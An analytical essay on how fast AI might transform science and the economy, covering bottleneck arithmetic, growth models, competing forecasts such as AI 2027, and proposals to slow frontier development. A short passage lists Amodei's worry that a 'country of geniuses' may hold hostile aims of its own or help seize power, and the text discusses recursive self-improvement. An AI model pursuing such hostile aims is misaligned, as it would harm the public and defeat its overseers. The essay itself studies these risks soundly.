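- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely buys only ten more days of forecast.
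- Human constraints. Laws, habits and governments change slowly. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, but regulation and what Amodei considers misplaced fears have reduced their impact.
- Physical laws. No AI can send a signal faster than light or unstir a pudding.

He expects most of these limits to loosen with time, though physical laws will not change. Clever researchers might use cells in a dish to learn what now requires live animals, design a bigger particle accelerator, or make clinical trials less cumbersome. He pictures a country of geniuses held up in its first years by everything around it, then gradually finding ways past many of the obstacles. He expects the same limits to apply to AI that improves AI, and thinks the effect on the rest of science will be smaller than people imagine.

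### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's guess that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 starts from the idea that a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. He thinks biology gets about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these account for more than half of its progress. Examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. He argues that many more talented researchers could find such things at least ten times as fast:

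1. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments.
2. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool.
3. Successful projects were often small or neglected at first, so money wasn't the main thing missing.
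4. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

The second point is weaker than it looks, because Amodei's list includes only successes. Biologists in the 1980s knew many other curious facts about bacteria that led nowhere, so CRISPR was an obvious thing to try only in hindsight. People who make several big discoveries may also have better laboratories and first pick of students. Amodei's argument makes it likely that biology lacks good ideas as well as equipment, but a tenfold speed-up is a guess, as he says himself.

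Amodei doubts that biology could go 100 times faster, because some experiments have to be done in order. Suppose a project needs four rounds of work, each with a year of thinking and six months of experiments, so that it takes six years. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, each round still takes a little over six months and the project takes about two years, which is only three times faster. But a company with enough laboratories could run 500 such projects at the same time, and after about two years without results it would get many at once. This is why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

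Clinical trials look like the worst bottleneck. Amodei blames bureaucracy for part of the delay, but he thinks much of it comes from drugs that barely work, since researchers need huge trials to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. He thinks his forecast would still hold if each drug took about a year. Treatments for ageing are harder to test. One that doubled the human lifespan might exist within the decade without anyone knowing that it worked, because the people who took it would not have had time to grow old.

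### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The project with four rounds is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole program. If a share p of the original time goes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the process that speeds up | That share goes 100 times faster | That share takes no time at all |
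|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

Once most of a process has been sped up greatly, speeding up that part further adds little. If 90% of a process already goes 100 times faster, infinitely fast thinking would raise the overall speedup only from 9.2 times to 10, while halving the time the remaining 10% takes would raise it to about 17. A laboratory of AI biologists should therefore put much of its effort into finding ways to run fewer and shorter experiments, as Amodei expects it to.

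For a single chain of work, his tenfold speed-up is possible only if at most 10% of the original time can't be shortened. For a hundredfold speed-up, the limit is 1%. Neither seems realistic for a drug that has to go through animal and human trials, which is why so much of his forecast depends on running many projects in parallel.

The economist Benjamin Jones takes up Amodei's phrase in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He models a laboratory that divides its budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A small improvement in the machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of the budget. If machines get 20% of the money, making them 10% better speeds up progress by about 2%. The return shrinks as the machines improve but grows as they take on more kinds of task. So once an AI is very good at analysing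 data, teaching it to plan experiments may speed up research more than making it a better analyst.

The speedup also depends on whether a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. For example, a chemist with unlimited simulations may need fewer real experiments to reach the same conclusion. Suppose machines take over half of all research tasks from people and are infinitely good at them, and the laboratory moves its money to the other half. In Jones's model, research then goes twice as fast if the tasks have to stay in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law, and four times as fast with a moderate amount of substitution.

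### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists use similar reasoning for entire countries. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a set of tasks that all have to get done. This Jones is Chad Jones of Stanford. He and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks "weak links" because, as with a chain, the worst one limits the whole. They ask what would happen if machines suddenly did some of the tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. GDP would grow by this factor:

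(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP spent on the automated tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra output from one task makes up for a shortfall in another. When σ is zero, extra output can't make up for the shortfall at all. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, which makes every task essential, and mostly use 0.3.

| What machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
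|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times GDP | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Tasks worth 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

If σ is 0.3, making office workers infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than a fifth. But that figure depends heavily on σ, especially once machines do nearly everything, and nobody can measure σ for a kind of automation that hasn't happened yet.

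The calculation also keeps the output of all other tasks fixed, but some displaced accountants would retrain as electricians or nurses. If all the labour and capital freed by automation moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the gain from automating cognitive work would be about 78% instead of 19%. That is an upper limit, because an accountant who retrains as an electrician would at first be less productive than an experienced one.

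History gives the weak-link view some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Chad Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Productivity has risen far less than that, and American growth has stayed at around 2% a year throughout. Once computers became extremely good at arithmetic, it no longer limited how much people could produce.

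Those computers could only do what somebody programmed them to do, whereas the case for AI rests on its doing far more kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks in American business had stayed frozen in 1950, while machines kept improving at those tasks, the country would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (the output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain) by 2023. Most of the benefit came from automating new tasks. On that evidence, an AI that is good at many things is worth much more than one that is superhuman at a few.

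Jones and Tonetti then project the process forward, with automation producing ideas that lead to more automation. If AI follows past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite incomes are impossible, but they appear in the projection because nothing in the model slows growth once the last human task is automated. If people always have to do a small share of the tasks, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve, which they put at 0.5% a year. They suggest that such tasks might include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

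The projections rest on a shaky measurement, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks people had automated in each period. From the answers, they calculated that machines have improved at tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the gap could be as small as 0.1 points. Their figures also change between versions. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), show growth in the fast scenario reaching 13% rather than 10%.

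Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, finds much of this sensible but expects automation to come sooner, and mainly for that reason predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes weak links.

The two camps also assume different kinds of AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation spreads through the economy task by task, so some weak links last for decades even in the fast scenario. A system as general as the one Amodei describes, with robots to act for it, might remove all of them within a few years, and growth in the model explodes once the last one is gone. Weak-link models are therefore much better evidence against fast growth from partly general AI than against fast growth from fully general AI.

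### When quality multiplies

In some work, one bad step does even more damage. In 1986 a faulty rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although almost everything else on board worked. Economists call production "O-ring" when the qualities of its tasks multiply, so that doing one badly ruins the whole product. Gans and Goldfarb add in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) that a worker who hands one task to a machine can concentrate on the others.

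Suppose a worker splits an eight-hour day among four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the four qualities multiplied together. At two hours each, output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend 2.67 hours on each of the other three, and their qualities multiply to about 19. The machine is therefore worth using even at a quality of 0.85, less than half the worker's 2. But when only one task is left, the worker spends all eight hours on it, so the machine must reach a quality of 8 to take over.

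Partial automation can raise a worker's pay, because the tasks that remain become more valuable. Jones gives the example of radiologists. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they are paid more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts that only add up the tasks AI can do will overstate job losses.

Checking may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time. They think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first because a person can judge the results in seconds. If a report takes ten hours to write and one to check, speeding up only the writing can make the whole job at most 11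 times faster, however many AI copies do the writing.

Catalini and colleagues also worry that automating junior work will leave fewer people who can check senior work, and that companies will be tempted to skip the checks. Skipping them would make output grow faster for a while, but unnoticed errors would accumulate. But verification doesn't always need a person, since a program can check a formal proof and a factory can test a sample of its products. The argument applies best to work like legal advice or company strategy, where mistakes are expensive and take a long time to notice.

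### A million researchers at once

Even when researchers have all the equipment they need, each extra one tends to add less, because researchers duplicate work and need time to read one another's results. Economists often describe this with a power law, in which the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.4, a million researchers are only about 250 times as fast as one (1,000,000^0.4 ≈ 251).

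The 0.4 comes from a discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, where a participant suggested it as a strong penalty. With that penalty, 50 times as many workers would achieve about as much as the original team working five times faster. Speed has no such penalty, so a researcher who thinks 50 times faster gets through a chain of ideas in a fiftieth of the time, at least until they have to wait for an experiment. Amodei's geniuses are both numerous and fast, and their speed may matter more than their number.

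Comparing a million workers with one is also a little misleading, since most fields already have thousands. A more useful question is what happens when a field's workforce grows a hundredfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a formula that also allows for ideas getting harder to find:

Growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. One estimate of β for the whole economy between 1930 and 2015 is 3.1, if λ is 1. A lower λ gives a lower estimate of β, because crowding then explains part of the slowdown. The table assumes that β falls in proportion to λ and that technology ordinarily improves by 1% a year.

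| λ | Speed-up at first from 100 times as many researchers | Years of ordinary progress in the first decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 times | 47 |
| 0.75 | 32 times | 91 |
| 1 | 100 times | 112 |

The last column varies much less than the middle one because the early burst fades as the easier ideas run out. The figures are surprisingly close to Amodei's 50 to 100 years, but this is partly luck, since they describe the whole economy rather than biology and assume that laboratories and instruments multiply along with the researchers.

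The choice of formula matters at least as much as the choice of λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a formula in which growth depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 10,000 researchers to a million would then make growth only 1.5 times as fast. It is hard to tell from history which formula is right, because the number of researchers and the difficulty of finding ideas have risen together.

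Trammell thinks all such formulas fail for very large numbers of researchers, since they imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. So the number of researchers a field can use depends on tools for dividing up the work, and developing those tools also takes research.

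Trammell expects the ease of coordinating copies to bring a large but limited one-off gain. He suggests giving increasingly large teams of agents the same problem for a fixed period to find the size at which extra agents stop helping. Until somebody does that on a large scale, any figure for the value of the millionth AI researcher is mostly guesswork.

### Research or everything else

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think that people who focus on AI scientists are looking in the wrong place. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will change the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs:

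1. Research and development (R&D) explains only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. About half came from more and better equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning by doing.
2. Employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more of it to automate.
3. Research is hard to automate. Of 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, Erdil and Barnett judged that only six need nothing beyond abstract reasoning. AI that could do the other eight could do most other jobs as well.
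4. AI research alone won't set off an explosion, because it needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas.

They think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow ten times faster than today, or more. But they expect ordinary workers to feel the effects well before AI transforms science.

Their figures don't quite support the first half of the argument. By their estimate, a given percentage increase in labour raises output about five times as much as the same increase in R&D. But research uses only a twentieth as much labour, so each additional AI worker would at first add about four times as much to output in research as elsewhere, provided the laboratories had room. Broad automation raises output more because the rest of the economy can absorb so many more workers. GDP also leaves out much of what people want from research. A cure for cancer, for example, would be worth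 far more to patients than it would add to output.

The third point now holds better in some fields than in others. Medical science still requires physical work, but research in AI and mathematics mostly doesn't. Companies also have reasons to automate this research early, since salaries are high, few regulations apply, and they know the work well. Failed attempts also matter less in research than in most jobs, such as surgery, because one good idea in mathematics can make up for 99 bad ones.

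On the fourth point, Erdil and Barnett concede that nobody has a good estimate of how far ideas can replace experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed but, unlike Erdil and Barnett, concludes that automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns and radically speed up progress.

Critics of Erdil and Barnett have also asked us to imagine a civilisation whose cleverest member is only as clever as today's average person, and where everyone thinks 50 times more slowly than we do. Its technology would surely advance much more slowly than ours. By the same reasoning, faster thinking ought to speed up our own technological progress.

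Amdahl's law shows why that doesn't necessarily follow. Suppose thinking takes up half the time in research and experiments the other half. Slowing the thinking down 50-fold makes research about 25 times slower, but speeding it up 50-fold makes research only about twice as fast. The slow civilisation spends 98% of its research time thinking, so faster minds would help it a lot, but we may already have most of that gain.

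How well the thought experiment applies to us depends on the field. A mathematician spends nearly all of a project thinking and so is in much the same position as the slow civilisation, but a team running a five-year drug trial is not. The thought experiment is therefore a good argument for rapid progress in some fields, but not in all of them.

### The record of 2026

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are nearly ideal fields for plentiful intelligence to speed up, because they need no laboratories, a computer can check a formal proof, and a thousand failed attempts use only computing time. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate answers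 is as hard as problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimisation. One was a new kind of algorithm for linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as a budget. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm needs doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. The other solution disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about how many edges it takes to get from one corner of a high-dimensional shape to another.

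This is much faster than these fields normally move, and it fits the bottleneck view very well. But it doesn't show that enough intelligence solves everything, since P versus NP, the best-known problem in computer science, was still open in early December, and experts disagreed about whether a proof was close. A fast proof also doesn't necessarily lead to fast change elsewhere. Companies already solve enormous linear programs with older methods, so the new algorithm may make little practical difference for some time.

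The wider economy has barely changed by comparison. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range over the previous two years. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Epoch AI estimates that official statistics understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss most of the income that the chip company Nvidia generates in the country. That correction reflects chip sales, though, so it is little help in judging whether the people using AI get more done.

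Bottlenecks are one possible explanation. If they were the main one, companies that had handed whole jobs to AI would still be waiting for permits, deliveries and human approval. Some surely are, but too few companies have handed over whole jobs to show whether bottlenecks are the main cause. Expert labour is not yet plentiful in most of the economy, so the 2.1% is weak evidence of what would happen if it were.

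Slow adoption explains more. In a Gallup survey from the same quarter, only 16% of US employees said they used AI at work every day. If AI made each of them 10% more productive, total output per hour would be 1.6% higher. Spread over several years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the statistics.

Adoption can also be slow for good reasons. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the value of automating one step depends on whether AI can do the neighbouring steps too. Suppose a job has five steps of 20 minutes each, and a person needs 15 minutes to check the AI's output. Automating one step saves five minutes, while automating all five with a single check at the end saves 85. But that works only if the AI usually gets all five steps right, which happens about a third of the time at 80% reliability per step and about 90% of the time at 98%. A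 company might sensibly automate very little until AI was reliable enough, and then reorganise the whole job at once.

Slow adoption is therefore partly a result of AI that isn't general or reliable enough. Epoch AI's researchers were eager to automate their own work and understood the tools well, so neither habit nor ignorance held them back, but they still couldn't hand over most of the tasks they tried. For whole jobs, the limits of the systems are probably the main reason the economy has changed so little, and slow adoption is the second.

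The three explanations lead to different expectations for the next few years. If the systems are the problem, productivity should pick up soon after they can do whole jobs reliably. If adoption is the problem, the gains will arrive more gradually, as they did with electricity and computers, which Jones notes took about 50 years to change the economy. If bottlenecks are the problem, output will grow much more slowly than the workforce, even at companies staffed largely by AI.

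## How the single-system picture shapes forecasts and policy

Forecasts of how fast AI will change the world range from a few weeks to several decades, although the forecasters have mostly seen the same benchmark results. Their disagreement predates large language models and stems largely from different premises about general intelligence.

### A few deep insights or a lot of content

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one project could build an AI that improved itself fast enough to leave everyone else behind. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), and "foom" is slang for that kind of sudden growth. Yudkowsky thought it could happen because he expected intelligence to depend on a few deep insights. Hanson expected it to depend on a large accumulation of facts, skills and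 small improvements, which many firms would build up and trade.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which develops a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the results to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

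Hanson also listed conditions that let one competitor beat the rest by a wide margin. One is lumpy design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose each firm has an even chance of getting any choice right, and a product's quality is the share of choices the firm gets right. With four choices, one firm in 16 gets everything right and one in 16 gets everything wrong. With 400 choices, about 95% of firms get between 45% and 55% right. Leaks also narrow the gap, because competitors copy what they can see. Hanson thought leaks were the main reason that the winners in farming and industry were less dominant than the winner at the beginning of life, when one form seems to have eliminated all the others.

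Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from life and human brains, the two cases in which he thought something really had taken over the world. His answer was mainly recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work. A mouse lets an engineer work a little faster but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that designs a better AI improves the designer itself.

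The development of language models partly supports both sides. Hanson was right that content matters, since developers train models on much of what people have written and then spend billions of dollars on further practice material. He was also right that advances leak to competitors. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor estimate that Chinese companies are at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. They argue that nobody can keep secrets in a field with hundreds of thousands of specialists, most of them in private companies.

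But a fairly short learning program absorbed the content from nearly every field at once, without anyone typing it in, which is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of intelligence. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules by hand, and it never came close to what language models can do. Yudkowsky's point about recursivity had no real test until AI could do a useful share of AI research, which has happened only recently. So far Hanson has been closer to right about whether one project would pull far ahead, but the feedback Yudkowsky cared about most is only now getting strong enough to measure.

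### Five current forecasts

Today's forecasters disagree along similar lines. The table compares Byrnes, Amodei, Erdil and Barnett of Epoch AI, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario.

| Forecast | Pace | Mechanism | Premises it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Two years at most from unimpressive to superintelligent | Somebody finds a simple, powerful way to learn | One system can learn whatever people can, and little besides insight holds it back |
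| AI Futures Project | AI probably replaces AI researchers in 2027, and perhaps all white-collar workers | AI speeds up AI research | AI can do one whole job, AI research, and the work of its copies adds up |
| Amodei | Powerful AI within a few years, then fast but limited change | A general model runs as millions of copies | All five, though physical and human limits weaken the last |
| Erdil and Barnett | Gradual automation, with very high growth possible later | AI takes over ordinary jobs | AI can do whole jobs, including physical ones, but need not be a single system |
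| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | People build products and organisations slowly adopt them | Adoption sets the pace, however capable the models are |

Byrnes expects the most sudden change because he thinks intelligence has a simple core that no one has found yet. *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one far beyond humans. By his account, AI 2027 allows millions of person-years for the same gap. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train an AI with human-level ability, and that a training run would take a couple of weeks. Early versions would be worse than language models, so hardly anyone would use them. He thinks the breakthrough is probably 5 to 25 years away.

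Byrnes's model for this is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games from scratch. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far past it. The comparison is weak, because AlphaZero could play against itself in a perfect simulation, and nobody has one for running a company. But Byrnes reasonably challenges people who expect a smooth takeoff to name something that would keep slowing the system down even after hundreds of person-years of work. Slow feedback from the real world seems to be the best candidate.

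His forecast is also hard to test. It implies that the world would look much as it does now until shortly before the breakthrough, so today's gradual progress is weak evidence against it. If language models reached superintelligence first, he would be wrong about them but might still be right about the simple core.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of takeoff as the effort that goes into improving AI, divided by how hard AI is to improve. Byrnes expects the difficulty to fall sharply, while the AI Futures Project expects the difficulty to keep rising but the effort to rise faster as AIs contribute. If the difficulty doubles while the effort triples, progress is still 1.5 times as fast.

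Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told this as the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group has since checked and revised its forecast several times:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%.
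- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that point a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates only slightly earlier. They acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in their original method, which relied on METR's time horizon, because it is unclear what horizon would amount to an automated coder.
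- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

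The November revision rests mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. If half the time in AI research is spent waiting for experiments, the other half has to go almost six times faster to produce that overall speed-up. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's model.

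METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, so the forecast depends heavily on an uncertain estimate from one company. The step from AI research to all white-collar work is even less certain, because much of that work leaves few records for a model to train on.

Amodei agrees with the AI Futures Project about much of the path to powerful AI. In January, he saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within a few. He also thought AI might be one to two years from building its next generation by itself. He disagrees with the group about what happens next, because he expects experiments, trials and institutions to slow even an AI equivalent to a country of geniuses.

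Erdil and Barnett also think very fast growth is possible, but they expect it to come from broad automation, so no single company has to make a breakthrough first. If AI transformed science while ordinary jobs stayed much the same, that would be evidence against their view.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal. They distinguish new AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from people's decisions to use those products. Better methods can arrive within months, but the other steps take as long as organisations need to retrain staff, change procedures and settle who is liable. *AGI is not a milestone* points out that annual growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%,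 and that this growth mattered so much because it lasted for decades.

Some products also need long testing outside the laboratory. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises his argument that developers of self-driving cars have to wait for failures on real roads before they can learn from them, and that many people would rather not be the test subjects.

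The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that companies and users often adopt AI recklessly. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. Grok's owner took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it for facts when it returned. The episode is good evidence of how people behave when a chatbot's mistakes do them little harm, but much weaker evidence about hospitals and power companies, whose uses of AI are closer to the high-consequence ones that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to change slowly.

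In July, Narayanan (2026) added a condition in *What will be left for us to work on?* He thinks the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones themselves. The AI Futures Project expects that to happen in 2027, so the two forecasts are less opposed than they seem. They still differ about what would follow, because Narayanan thinks no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

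### What the picture does to people's thinking

The idea of one system that can replace experts encourages people to ask when it will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor trace this habit to a comparison with the Manhattan Project. Everyone can tell whether a bomb has exploded, and its effects are immediate. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be as obvious or its effects to be immediate.

If AI takes over another 5% of computer-based work each year, starting in 2027, someone who defines AGI as AI that can do half of that work will date it to the end of 2036, and someone who requires 95% will date it to the end of 2045. Neither year would bring more change than the years before it. Giving AGI a date makes more sense if one ability sets off rapid progress in the rest, as AI research does in the AI 2027 scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is possible and want early warning systems for it,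 but they note that AI could meet a definition of AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

The single-system picture also encourages people to compare AI systems with human workers. AI 2027 describes the agents of 2025 as functioning "more like employees", and the drop-in remote worker is essentially an employee too. The comparison can hide the difference between what a system can do and what people let it do. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes both. Proving a theorem takes ability, but ordering materials or giving people instructions also takes someone's permission.

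One objection to the worker image is that it pushes designers to build more autonomous agents than customers need. Companies design roles for people, so a role is a poor guide to what the company wants done. A firm that employs an invoice clerk, for instance, needs invoices matched with orders and the right amounts paid. An AI built to imitate the clerk would have an email account, access to the bank and freedom to decide what to do next. A narrower system could match the invoices and send any mismatches to a person, with no power to move money. Drexler's AI services follow this approach.

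The objection is strongest for routine work. Some customers are paying for autonomy, because a researcher who has to approve every step of a long experiment gains little from an agent. But designers can decide case by case how much autonomy to allow, which is easy to forget when a phrase assumes the system is a digital employee.

The third effect concerns power. Amodei imagines 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. They can take ten actions for every one the rest of the world takes. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about:

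- The geniuses may have hostile aims of their own.
- Terrorists could use obedient geniuses as mercenaries.
- A dictator or company could use them to seize power.
- Even a peaceful country of geniuses could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.
- So much change at once could destabilise societies indirectly.

Amodei is surely right that it would be absurd to dismiss his imaginary country of geniuses. But in his thought experiment, the geniuses appear all at once, in one place, in a world that has nothing similar. Real AI systems follow weaker versions that governments, rivals and criminals have already used, so the leading company's systems would probably face millions of others only slightly less capable.

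A small lead could still matter if progress were fast enough. At ten times the usual pace, a rival six months behind would lack five years' worth of ordinary progress. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a lead of a few months is critical. Their doubt is reasonable at the pace they expect, but much less so at the pace described in AI 2027.

If developers solve continual learning, the leading company could extend its lead by pooling what the copies of its AI learn. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* quotes a question from Patel, who thought that the company whose copies learned every job in the economy would get further ahead of its competitors.

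Some people who believe in a single powerful system don't think control will lie with whoever owns the largest datacenter. If Byrnes is right about the cost of training, tens of thousands of groups could build a superintelligence, and a government that watched every large datacenter could still miss a group that built one.

The best defence of the single-system picture is that it gets people to take large changes seriously. Amodei says he wrote his essay to "jolt people awake", and a country of geniuses is easier to imagine than a rising line on a chart. People can also measure how wrong a detailed story is. AI 2027 gave numbers and dates, so its team could work out how far reality lagged behind the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of change "over decades" is harder to check, although they also try to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology.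 The single-system picture is less useful for planning, because a planner needs to know which abilities will come first, who will have them and what the AI will be allowed to access.

### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, he proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He also wants governments to be able to block the release or training of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

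The speed limit follows from the idea that one improved system can speed up everything after it. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

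In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time each measure would gain. The estimates are medians from wide ranges.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
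| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

The training delay has so little effect because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using their current best AI model, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

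A simple example gives a similar figure. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do as much as they would have done in 9.3 days with the new one, so they lose 4.7 days. Over six generations of models, they lose 28 days. If research stopped completely during each wait, they would lose 84 days.

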